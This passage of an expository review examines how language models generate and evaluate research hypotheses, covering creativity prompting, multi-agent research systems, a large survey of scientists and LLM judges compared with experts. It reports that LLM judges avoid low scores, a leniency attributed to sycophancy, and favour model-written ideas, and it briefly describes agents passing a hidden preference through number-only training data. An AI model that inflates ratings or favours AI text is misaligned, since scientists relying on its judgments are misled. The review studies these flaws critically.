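With the same prompt, average creativity among the top 1% of proposals was 0.462 when the model saw the full description and 0.530 when it saw the short one. Performance alone rose from 0.524 to 0.571, a difference about the size of the uncertainty in each figure. The clearest gain was in how hard it was to foresee that an idea would work, which rose from 0.609 to 0.713. Researchers with PhD-level training broadly confirmed this when they rated successful proposals without knowing their source. They gave the new method's proposals an average of 3.64 out of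 5 for non-obviousness, compared with 2.97 for proposals from a prompt that asked the model to reason by analogy.

Shortening the description reduced repetition only slightly. Judging by the team's originality scores, the typical idea occurred about 1.2 times in each set of 112 proposals with the short description and 1.4 times with the full one. With the weakest of the comparison prompts, it occurred nearly seven times. The wording of the prompt therefore affected repetition more than withholding information did.

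These results are somewhat at odds with one of Bao and colleagues' checks. When they replaced the context and puzzle with a paper's longer introduction, with the authors' hypotheses removed, the models' hypotheses barely changed. Perhaps the puzzle already contains enough to anchor a model, so adding text makes no difference but removing some might. Nobody has tested this on their puzzles, but it would be simple to shorten them step by step and see whether the hypotheses become more varied and whether any of the new ones are null hypotheses.

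The second stage selects which proposals to test. Xu and colleagues trained a model on 40,733 earlier proposals and their results to identify the best ones. When it discarded half of a new set, it kept 82% of the proposals that turned out to be in the top 5% for performance. Prompting a language model for this worked much less well. Adding both stages to an existing discovery system improved its final score on all five tasks they tried, though sometimes only slightly. The score rose from 0.906 to 0.918 on a gene expression task and from 0.629 to 0.679 on detecting anomalies in data.

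All of those earlier proposals concerned the same twelve tasks, an average of about 3,400 tested ideas per task. Testing that many is feasible when a test means running a program. A laboratory that needs a month for each experiment will never have such a record, so it would have the unusual ideas but no quick way to sort them.

### Teaching the model to be creative

Psychologists have described several ways in which people arrive at new ideas, and *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) builds these directly into a system. The system collects up to 20 papers on a topic and turns them into a network of problems, methods, results and claims. A language model then develops a proposal by editing the network with four operations. It can link two unconnected items through a new concept, carry a relation over from one pair of items to another, extend the network by one step, or make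 an earlier addition more specific. Software checks that each edit has the right form before accepting it.

Yu and colleagues ran the system on 40 topics with two models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2. Other language models, after looking up related papers, rated the novelty of its ideas' methods at 6.63 and 6.74 out of 10, compared with 5.36 and 4.87 when GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 answered a single prompt. The system's five ideas for a topic were also more distinct from one another than those of any other system they tried. The judges' novelty scores correlated only modestly with those of human experts, at 0.39.

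The team then tested the system with parts removed. Without the four operations, but with the same papers and several rounds of free revision, novelty was almost unchanged on GPT-5.4 and 0.37 points lower on GLM-5.2. After correction for multiple comparisons, no removal significantly changed novelty. The formal operations leave a record of where an idea came from, which a scientist may find useful, but there is no good evidence that they make the idea better.

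Greater originality also came with lower feasibility. Among systems running on GPT-5.4, an earlier one called The AI Scientist produced the most feasible ideas, scoring 7.90 for feasibility but only 4.69 for originality. Yu and colleagues' system scored 4.97 for feasibility and 6.75 for originality. Feasibility scores may underrate unusual ideas, however. When Yu and colleagues had programs carry out ideas for eight machine learning tasks, their system won 75% of its comparisons with other AI systems, against 56% for a newer version of The AI Scientist that used the same software to run its experiments.

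### Many agents working together

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code, over many steps. The evidence so far is discouraging on whether a group of agents can produce the variety that one model lacks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, cites one study in which groups of agents did worse than their strongest single member, and another in which agents pursued less varied questions than human researchers did. In Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote two papers on questions that people had already studied. The original researchers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and found no novel contribution in either.

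In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) report better results from Station, a simulated research community they built. Six agents work in it at a time, three running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. They choose their own directions, run experiments, write to one another and publish papers in an internal archive. Du and Chung gave them the main questions of three recent machine learning papers, withheld the findings and cut off web access. The agents recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. OpenAI's multi-agent version of Codex recovered 15.4%, and a version of The AI Scientist recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model.

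This success depended on more than variety. Du and Chung had added a supervisor that makes each agent stick to its chosen direction for a minimum period, and regular pauses in which agents reconsider whether their work matters. They removed both on only one task, where recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9% with the same mix of models. Without these additions, agents tended to collect easy observations and move on, so they had more trouble following one direction far enough than finding different ones.

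Rediscovery is also an odd test of divergence, because good ideas that the original researchers didn't have earn no credit. Du and Chung partly made up for this by asking an author of one of the papers to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond it. That author gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, because they focused on details that would reveal little about the main question. In this case, the agents did diverge from the human researchers, but mostly in directions that one of those researchers thought not worth taking.

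On a task with no original paper to recover, the agents did find something new. They studied how one model can pass on a preference, such as a liking for cats, to another through training data that consists only of numbers. The transfer worked best when the second model was trained with a moderate number of adjustable parameters, a result other researchers reported independently at about the same time. The agents then restored a failed transfer by adjusting only that model's early layers, which, to Du and Chung's knowledge, nobody had reported before.

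The results of a much larger experiment are consistent with the review. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026), a study of 900 agents in 35 laboratories found that they produced more rigorous research than people but introduced far fewer novel concepts. If the agents run on only a handful of models, they are closer to a few researchers answering the same question hundreds of times than to 900 researchers with different views. Even using many models may not match human variety, since the 66 models in Moon and colleagues' experiment covered a much narrower range than the same number of people.

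## Which AI hypotheses scientists would pursue

The models' hypotheses, however varied, change research only if scientists pursue them. Bao and colleagues asked each scientist to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to study each of five AI hypotheses in a new paper. They then looked at how the higher-rated hypotheses differed from the rest.

### Comparing scientists with themselves

The scientists had also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Because some people rate more harshly than others, the team compared each rating with the same scientist's average. If a harsh rater whose novelty ratings average 3 gives one hypothesis a 5, and a lenient rater whose ratings average 7 gives another a 9, both hypotheses count as two points above the rater's average for novelty.

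The team then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts willingness to pursue from several things at once, to 23,615 sets of ratings. In short form it is

$$W_{ij} = c_i + 0.12\,(N_{ij}-\bar N_i) + 0.13\,(F_{ij}-\bar F_i) + 0.31\,(P_{ij}-\bar P_i) + 1.28\,(S_{ij}-\bar S_i)$$

where *W* is the predicted willingness of scientist *i* to pursue hypothesis *j*. *N*, *F* and *P* are the ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, *S* is the cosine similarity between the hypothesis and the scientist's own, and a bar marks the scientist's average. The term *c* covers everything that stays the same across one scientist's five hypotheses, such as field, seniority and the averages themselves.

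Suppose a sleep researcher rates the hypothesis "regular coffee drinkers fall asleep on time but wake early" as two points more novel and one point less probable than the hypotheses she usually sees. If it is otherwise typical, her predicted willingness to pursue it changes by only 2 × 0.12 − 0.31 = −0.07 points. About two and a half extra points of novelty make up for one lost point of probability.

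Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists are risk-averse, but the wording of the survey allows a simpler explanation. It described a hypothesis with a probability rating of 1 as "incoherent, logically flawed, and very likely to be false", and a scientist who turns down an incoherent idea isn't avoiding risk. A rating of 5 meant an even chance of being true, so one could test for risk aversion by repeating the analysis with only the hypotheses rated 5 or higher. Each scientist also gave all their ratings of a hypothesis in one sitting, and someone who likes a hypothesis may rate it higher on every measure.

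Scientists in the survey were also told that a probable hypothesis should be intuitive. This puts null hypotheses at a disadvantage, because denying an effect that everyone expects is rarely intuitive. If scientists do choose hypotheses this way, they may pass over the few nulls that models propose. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models' bias against proposing nulls and the scientists' bias against pursuing them reinforce each other. This is plausible, but the models proposed too few nulls for the survey to test it well.

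### Resemblance to one's own work

Bao and colleagues call similarity the strongest single correlate of willingness, and its coefficient, 1.28, is the largest of the four. But the coefficients have different units. The one for probability is the change in willingness per point on a nine-point scale, while the one for similarity is the change per whole unit of cosine similarity, roughly the difference between an unrelated text and an identical one. Five hypotheses about the same puzzle never differ by nearly that much. If one is 0.1 closer to the scientist's own idea than another, the predicted difference in willingness is 0.13 points, about the same as for one extra point of novelty.

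The size of the coefficient also depends on the embedding model. The scientists' answers are the same each time, but the coefficient rises to 7.91 with SPECTER2 and falls to 0.68 when the team also subtracts the shared context and puzzle.

Dividing each coefficient by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, removes the units and gives roughly 50 for probability, 20 for novelty, 20 for feasibility and 11 for similarity. In a regression like this one, that ratio roughly indicates how much of the variation in willingness is associated with each factor. Similarity's effect is clearly real but, by this measure, the weakest of the four.

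Scientists also rated a hypothesis that was 0.1 more similar to their own as about 0.34 points more probable and 0.23 points more feasible, but 0.32 points less novel. Because probability counts for much more than novelty, these differences together add about 0.10 points to the 0.13-point increase in willingness above.

There are innocent reasons for this preference. The scientists had already finished their papers, so their data may have supported hypotheses close to their own, and they had the equipment and skills to study them. The preference still matters for divergence, because even if reasoning models offer a wide range of hypotheses, much of that range will go unused if scientists keep choosing the ones nearest to what they already do.

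### Senior scientists and social scientists

Bao and colleagues measured seniority mainly by how a scientist's yearly citations rank within the field, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The most cited scientist in a field was predicted to be 0.16 points less willing to pursue a hypothesis than the least cited one who gave the same ratings. When scientists were ranked by yearly publications instead, the gap was 0.10 points. Doubling the years since a scientist's first publication lowered predicted willingness by about 0.03 points. These differences are small on a seven-point scale.

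Senior scientists did not rate the hypotheses as significantly less novel, feasible or probable. A real difference could have gone undetected, so the team tested whether seniority was more strongly related to willingness to pursue the hypotheses than to each of the ratings, and it was. Equivalence tests also ruled out effects on the ratings as large as the effect on willingness before adjusting for the ratings, but not effects as large as the smaller, adjusted one. Senior scientists therefore seem more reluctant than their ratings can explain, but they may still rate hypotheses somewhat differently from junior scientists.

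Most of this reluctance comes from social science. When the team let the effect of seniority vary by field, the coefficient there was −0.51. The figures imply about −0.06 in biology, −0.07 in chemistry and −0.12 in medicine, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that none of these three is clearly different from zero. The evidence outside social science is therefore weak, although Bao and colleagues write that senior scientists in every field are less willing.

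Differences between fields follow the same pattern. Overall, medical scientists were the most willing to pursue the AI hypotheses and social scientists the least, with a gap of 0.23 points after adjusting for ratings. Among the least cited third of scientists, the largest gap between any two fields was 0.08 points, and no gap was significant. Among the most cited third, medical scientists scored 0.37 points above social scientists, who were also significantly below biologists and chemists. The other three fields did not differ significantly from one another.

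Bao and colleagues describe these gaps as something that grows as scientists gain standing in their field. A survey taken at one time can't show that, because its junior and senior scientists are different people. Today's junior social scientists may keep their present attitudes as they become senior.

Experience with AI doesn't seem to explain which scientists are willing to pursue AI hypotheses. Scientists with one standard deviation more experience were 0.007 points less willing, and an equivalence test ruled out effects much larger than 0.03 in either direction. The team measured experience by the share of a scientist's past papers that used or studied AI, so someone who uses a chatbot every day but never publishes on AI would count as having none.

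It is also unclear whether senior scientists object to AI in particular. They may have fuller research plans or be less interested in anyone else's ideas. If they had also rated hypotheses from colleagues, their ratings could have helped distinguish these explanations from an objection to AI.

### Why social science ideas scored lowest

Social scientists rated the AI hypotheses lower on novelty, feasibility and probability than scientists in any other field did, though the differences were small. Bao and colleagues suggest that the cause is theoretical pluralism, meaning several rival frameworks can explain the same thing. An economist might explain a fall in voter turnout by the costs and benefits of voting, and a sociologist by weakening community ties. Models tend to reproduce common patterns, and in such a field there may be no common answer to learn. A hypothesis that makes sense in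 one tradition may also look wrong to a scientist from another. In support, Bao and colleagues cite a study by Lamers and colleagues of more than four million articles, which found that authors expressed disagreement most often in the social sciences and humanities.

Bao and colleagues tested two rival explanations. One is that models see too little social science in training. The team took 100 papers from each field and checked what share of the three-word sequences in their contexts and puzzles appeared in a sample of Dolma, a public collection of training text. The share was 71% for social science, 72% for medicine, 66% for biology and 65% for chemistry. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, as the team partly acknowledges, because social scientists use more everyday language. A phrase such as "feelings toward the" can appear in the collection even if it contains little research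 on political hostility.

The other rival comes from the philosophers Mohseni, Herrmann and Orona. They argue that people already understand a good deal about human behavior, so social scientists can publish only what goes beyond common sense. A model that has absorbed common sense should then propose hypotheses that are obvious and probably true. This would explain why social scientists rated the hypotheses as less novel, but it doesn't explain why they also rated them as less probable.

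Bao and colleagues call pluralism an interpretation rather than a finding, and ruling out two rival explanations does not establish it. One of their results fits this explanation poorly. If social scientists marked down ideas from other traditions, resemblance to their own hypotheses should matter more to them than to other scientists. In the regression, the effect of resemblance on willingness did not differ significantly between fields. This test is indirect because the regression had already adjusted for the ratings, but the team could easily run the same comparison on the ratings themselves.

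Bao and colleagues also describe social scientists as prizing the surprising, but their regression supports only the weaker claim that improbability deterred social scientists less than it deterred researchers in biology and medicine. When a hypothesis was three points less probable than usual, willingness to pursue it fell by about 0.8 points in social science and 1.0 in biology and medicine. Extra novelty had about the same effect in every field. They attribute the greater caution in biology and medicine to the cost of failed experiments, which they did not measure.

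Social scientists may simply rate more harshly. Comparing each scientist's ratings with their own average removes this problem from the results on willingness, but not from comparisons of average ratings between fields. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a rating of 5 means the same thing in each field.

### Knowing that the ideas came from AI

All the scientists knew they were rating AI hypotheses. The invitation email told them that some scientists in a pilot study had found such ideas thought-provoking, while the rest thought them plausible but vague. The consent page warned that some hypotheses might be intentionally weak. Either message could have changed how the scientists read the hypotheses.

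Other experiments suggest that the label matters, though not always by much. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes one in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned where the answers came from, and another in which disclosure reduced the advantage of AI-written advertisements over human ones. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted others less after learning that those others had used AI. The label had a much weaker effect in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), where researchers who knew that a scientific abstract was AI-written were only marginally less confident that it would be accepted.

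Bao and colleagues argue that comparisons within the survey remain informative because everyone received the same disclosure. This is a good defense of comparisons among one scientist's five hypotheses, which all carried that disclosure, but it works less well for comparisons between groups. If senior social scientists dislike AI more than junior ones do, the disclosure would lower their willingness more, and the result would look the same as the one the team found.

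The scientists' answers also did not commit them to anything. Bao and colleagues told them they were free to pursue any hypothesis they liked, but the paper does not report whether anyone did. A scientist who answers "very much" on a survey may still not spend a year and a grant on the idea. Only about 6% of the 112,101 scientists invited took part. They resembled those who did not in age, publications, citations and experience with AI, but the team could not compare the two groups' opinions of AI.

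The most important gap is that the scientists did not rate human hypotheses alongside the AI ones. The AI hypotheses received average ratings near the middle of the scale, which would be poor if colleagues' ideas usually scored 8 but good if they usually scored 4. The survey therefore can't show whether scientists find AI hypotheses better or worse than human ones. Language models rated the AI hypotheses as more novel, but their ratings can't replace scientists' own.

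### Blind comparisons of AI and human ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Some wrote research ideas, and some reviewed both human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel (5.64 to 4.84 out of 10, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026) and slightly less feasible.

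The comparison was uneven because the AI system produced about 4,000 starting ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest, whereas each person contributed a single idea. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such experiments, makes clear that the result applies to the whole process of generating and selecting ideas. The result doesn't show that a typical AI idea was more novel than a typical human one.

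Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out some of the same ideas. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea from that person's preferred topics, without revealing its source. The AI system had produced 24 of the ideas and people had produced 19. The researchers could adjust the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up as a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

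| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but it is less certain that the human ideas were better. The final differences are significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same paper are not independent. When each idea gets one average score, none of the differences is significant.

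The reviewers rated the quality of the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about equally for both groups, so poor execution of the AI ideas is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers assigned AI ideas spent fewer hours on them, 94 compared with 113, though they knew their topics slightly better.

Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, which is the more troubling result for Bao and colleagues' survey. The AI ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to be less exciting once someone had tried them. If this holds in other fields, a scientist's willingness to pursue a hypothesis may be a poor guide to whether it is worth pursuing. But the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the scores themselves are poor evidence about current models.

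In a newer study, *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2025 and 2026 access to computing papers published through 2025 and had them write research proposals. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 of these proposals and 96 papers that people published in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the human papers averaged 49 overall, and the AI proposals averaged 39. The gap was 4 points for presentation but 20 for expected success.

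The reviewers labeled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, along with 39% of the human papers, so any prejudice against AI could still have affected the scores. The comparison also favors people because a published paper usually reports an idea that worked well enough to write up, while the ideas in the proposals had not been tested this way. Scores varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 3 points of the human papers overall and scored higher for soundness, presentation and contribution, although the reviewers saw only 16 of its proposals. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, was 27 points behind the human papers.

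Half of the AI proposals had no counterpart among the human papers the team compared them with. Reviewers gave these proposals an average of 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for those that resembled a human paper. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unusual proposals were weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked.

That may be right, but nobody carried out the proposals. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey also gave lower probability ratings to hypotheses less like their own, and a reviewer may doubt an idea simply because it is unfamiliar. Experiments could show which explanation is correct, and they are relatively cheap in computing, the subject of all three comparisons. In biology and medicine, where most of Bao and colleagues' papers come from, carrying out even 43 ideas would be a far larger undertaking.

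## How automated judges compare with scientists

Nobody can test every hypothesis that a language model proposes, so the hypotheses need sorting first. Developers often leave this to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare ideas. Bao and colleagues compared such judges with more than 25,000 sets of scientists' ratings. The judges seldom gave any hypothesis a low score, which is the second sense of "rarely says no".

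### Scores in the upper middle

The team tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. Each judge received a paper's context and puzzle, one hypothesis, and the definitions and nine-point scales that the scientists had used for novelty, feasibility and probability. The team prompted it to act as an experienced scientist. In some runs the prompt also included the author's own hypotheses, so that the judge could adopt that person's point of view.

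No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any of the three qualities, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Even at 0.35, one set of ratings accounts for only about 12% (0.35 squared) of the variation in the other. Deep Research agreed most closely with the scientists. Adding the author's hypotheses improved agreement slightly, and probability was the easiest quality to match.

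Part of this shortfall may arise because some scientists rate everything harshly, and a judge has no way to detect this in the person whose ratings it has to match. Only the author rated each hypothesis, so it is also unclear how well a second scientist would have matched the author's ratings.

Two smaller studies did compare judges with several experts, and the judges performed much better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. Scores from GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than any of Bao and colleagues' judges, correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 72 ideas. The ideas also came from six systems, so they may have varied more in quality than five hypotheses about one puzzle, which would make agreement easier.

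The other study, *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026), used 98 ideas from Si and colleagues' first experiment. The judge's novelty scores differed from an individual expert's by 1.70 points on a ten-point scale, and the experts' scores differed from one another's by 1.73. This is a weak test, because a judge can pass it by always giving a middle score. If two experts give an idea a 4 and an 8, they differ by four points, but a judge that gives every idea a 6 differs from each expert by only two.

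Bao and colleagues' judges gave scores near the middle of the scale, or slightly above it. They rarely gave the very low and very high scores that scientists gave routinely. The team then told the judges to give a 1 or a 9 when a hypothesis was clearly poor or excellent, but this raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

A tendency to flatter doesn't explain the bunching by itself, because the judges avoided 9s as well as low scores. The bunching also doesn't explain the low correlations. If the scientists' scores were squeezed into a range from 5 to 7 with their order preserved, the results would still correlate almost perfectly with the originals, apart from rounding. The judges therefore used too little of the scale and, separately, often ranked hypotheses differently from the scientists.

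Newer models also avoid low ratings. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced recent journal articles to short pitches without methods or results. They asked models to sort the pitches into four tiers matching the standing of the journals that had published the articles. In management research, eleven leading models from early 2026 were right 31.1% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Six of them put none of the 120 pitches in the lowest tier, although 30 belonged there. Across eight fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 3% of the lowest-tier pitches and 11% of the highest-tier ones.

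A journal's standing is only a rough guide to the quality of an idea, but that doesn't explain why a judge would put nothing in one category. Gong and colleagues attribute the leniency to training on human preferences, and Bao and colleagues similarly suggest sycophancy as a cause.

*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested how well models judge the novelty of 1,381 research ideas that experts had already judged. The models' reasons closely matched the experts', but their novelty scores differed considerably from the experts' scores. Reasoning models did consistently better than non-reasoning ones, though none did well.

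### Whether judges favor AI ideas

In a separate test, Bao and colleagues had two of the judges rate the authors' and the models' hypotheses for 5,000 puzzles. DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the authors' 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36, respectively. The authors' hypotheses scored 2% to 4% higher on feasibility and probability, but these differences were not significant.

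The novelty gap may come partly from the setup. The rubric defines novelty by how far a hypothesis goes beyond the accompanying context. A language model wrote that context from the authors' introduction, which normally leads up to their hypothesis, so their hypothesis was likely to look expected. The models, however, were told to be creative. Human reviewers in Si and colleagues' blind comparison also rated AI ideas as more novel, so a gap in this direction does not by itself show that the judges were biased. Bao and colleagues say only that the gap documents a tendency of the judges.

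Evidence of bias is stronger when experts judge the same material and disagree with the automated judges. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by models with questions from real papers. LLM judges consistently rated the models' questions as highly novel, and favored them even more strongly when comparing them directly with the papers' questions. Experts in the field preferred the papers' questions. Many of the models' questions were narrow or tied too closely to their source, problems the judges often missed unless prompted to check for them.

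One possible reason is that models prefer their own work. DeepSeek R1 was both a judge and one of the 26 models that wrote hypotheses. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that such a preference is hard to measure because a model that picks its own answer may have written the better one.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) kept writing style from affecting scores by having ten models select constraints for a story from a shared list and then judge one another's selections. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, their preference for their own disappeared. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Bao and colleagues did not label hypotheses by author in their prompt, so labels can't explain their result.

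*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If that is right, using an automated judge from a different company than the model being judged would not remove the bias toward AI writing.

### Simpler measures of novelty

Researchers also estimate novelty with formulas that don't ask a model for its opinion. Most of them measure how much a hypothesis differs from its context and puzzle. The simplest takes every sequence of two or three words in each text and computes

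$$\text{novelty} = 1 - \frac{\text{sequences found in both texts}}{\text{sequences found in either text}}$$

Suppose the context is "coffee delays sleep in adults". The hypothesis "coffee delays sleep in smokers" shares three of its four two-word sequences with the context, and the two texts contain five different sequences in total, so its novelty is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The hypothesis "caffeine postpones slumber in adults" shares only "in adults", so its novelty is 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86. The second hypothesis only rewords the context, but it scores more than twice as high as the first, which adds information.

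Other measures try to get past the wording in different ways:

- Semantic distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the hypothesis and the context.
- Cross-entropy measures how rare the hypothesis's words are in the context.
- Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds the hypothesis after reading the context.
- An inference model estimates whether the hypothesis follows from the context or contradicts it, and a hypothesis that follows counts as less novel.
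- GraphEval, which Bao and colleagues trained on some of the scientists' ratings, links similar hypotheses in a network and predicts each one's novelty partly from its neighbors.

The team tested all of these measures on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, checking whether each measure gave the higher score to the hypothesis that a scientist had rated higher. All of them performed near chance. For perplexity, the team averaged the scores from four language models. Those scores correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.94 but had little or no correlation with the scientists' ratings. Scores from several models can therefore agree closely without measuring what scientists mean by novelty.

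### Rating two ideas or choosing between them

Bao and colleagues tested the LLM judges on the same pairs in two ways. They first had each judge rate the hypotheses separately and counted the higher-rated one as its choice. They then showed the judge both hypotheses and asked which was better.

| Judge and method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research, separate ratings | 43% | 41% | 55% |
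| Deep Research, direct choice | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1, separate ratings | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1, direct choice | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, separate ratings | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct choice | 53% | 58% | 60% |

Gemini's 30% on novelty is below the 50% expected from a coin toss, more likely because of ties than because it ranked novelty in reverse. The scientists never gave both hypotheses in a pair the same rating, but the judges often did, and a tie can't match the scientists' choice. A judge that ties on half the pairs and is right on 60% of the rest would score 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Tossing a coin for each tie would raise that to 55%, about what Gemini achieved when it had to choose. The low figures therefore mostly reflect how often the judges tied, and are a poor measure of how well they could tell the hypotheses apart.

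Gong and colleagues found a similar contrast. Gemini 3.1 Pro put only 38.8% of the management pitches in the right tier, but picked the better of two pitches 77.3% of the time. A model can evidently be bad at rating ideas on a scale but fairly good at ranking them. A scientist who wants a model to reject some ideas could therefore ask it to compare them. But a comparison always produces a winner, so it can't show that all the ideas are bad.

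Direct choices also depend on the order and wording of the question. Bao and colleagues report that swapping the order of the hypotheses, or asking whether B is worse than A instead of whether A is better than B, changed the results significantly. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) cites other work in which judges were sensitive to presentation order and cues of authority.

One safeguard is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and give credit only if it picks the right answer both times. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to test whether models could tell which of two papers had more citations. Random guessing would score 25%. The smallest model tested scored 5% before training, presumably because it usually chose the same position regardless of which paper was there. Applying the rule to Bao and colleagues' judges would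 show how much of the 53% to 61% remains.

### Training a judge on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues also trained their own judge, a reward model, which is a model trained on human preferences to score text. Theirs scores each hypothesis separately on the three qualities. They started from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, so that differences in how harshly scientists rate would not distort the comparisons.

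Five hypotheses make ten pairs, but the team used only the four that link each hypothesis to the next. The other six often follow from those four, because if the first hypothesis beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must beat the third. When the team included such pairs, the model was right on about 90% of the training pairs but on fewer than 60% of new ones, which suggests that it had memorized the answers.

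The training uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. For each quality, the loss, or penalty, for a pair is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\Delta - \lambda m), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where Δ is the reward model's score for the hypothesis the scientist rated higher, minus its score for the other. The margin *m* is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and λ sets how much that gap matters. Training adjusts the model to make the loss smaller.

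Suppose a sleep researcher rates "regular drinkers fall asleep on time but wake early" 7 for novelty and "the delay is shorter in regular drinkers" 4, so the gap *m* is 3. The reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, so its gap Δ is 1.5. With λ at 0.1, the loss is −ln σ(1.5 − 0.3) = −ln σ(1.2) ≈ 0.26. If the model's scores were reversed, Δ would be −1.5 and the loss would be −ln σ(−1.8) ≈ 1.95, more than seven times as large.

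With λ at 1, the original scores give a loss of −ln σ(−1.5) ≈ 1.70, even though they put the two hypotheses in the right order. To reduce the loss, the model has to score the two hypotheses much further apart, as the scientist did. The best value of λ was 1 for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry and 0 for medicine, so the margin doesn't always help.

Bao and colleagues write that training on pairs from the same scientist makes it irrelevant how that person spaces out their ratings, as long as the order stays the same. This is true of the test, which only checks the order. In training, it is true only when λ is 0, because a scientist who uses the whole scale produces larger margins than one who stays between 4 and 6.

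The team trained one general model on all four fields and a separate model for each field. The table gives the models' accuracy on pairs from scientists whose ratings were not in the training data.

| Field | Novelty, general | Novelty, own field | Feasibility, general | Feasibility, own field | Probability, general | Probability, own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63% | 69% | 57% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
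| Chemistry | 63% | 60% | 59% | 48% | 68% | 62% |
| Medicine | 62% | 67% | 66% | 60% | 68% | 66% |
| Social science | 63% | 64% | 62% | 62% | 64% | 67% |

The biology and social science models beat the general model on all three qualities, though the social science model barely did so on feasibility. The chemistry model was worse than the general model on all three. Only 3% of the preprints were in chemistry, so it had little training data. If chemistry has the same share of the test pairs, there are only about 150 chemistry pairs, and the model's 48% accuracy is indistinguishable from guessing.

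Models trained on a single quality usually did badly on the others. Those trained only on novelty picked the more feasible hypothesis in 41% to 49% of pairs. Reward scores rarely tie, so results below 50% suggest that the more novel hypotheses tended to be less feasible.

### What "up to 27%" means

Bao and colleagues write that their models improve on the strongest existing ones by up to 27%. This is a relative gain, probably calculated from the biology results. Averaged over the three qualities, their biology model is right about 66% of the time, compared with about 52% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best existing reward model they tested. The difference is 14 percentage points, which is about 27% of 52.

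This comparison favors the new model because it compares biology pairs with pairs from all four fields, and because the existing reward models were not trained on scientists' opinions of hypotheses.

LLM judges that choose directly are a harder test for the general model. Deep Research averages about 60% without any training on the survey, and the general model's best score was about 61.5% when the team compared candidate models. A gap that small could be due to chance, but Deep Research's answers would still vary with the wording of the question.

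The reward model's prompt also included the scientist's own hypotheses, which the direct judges did not see. Scientists find hypotheses close to their own more probable and less novel, so a reward model could gain accuracy just by measuring that resemblance. One could check this by always picking the hypothesis closest to the scientist's own as the more probable and the farthest as the more novel, then counting how often those picks are right.

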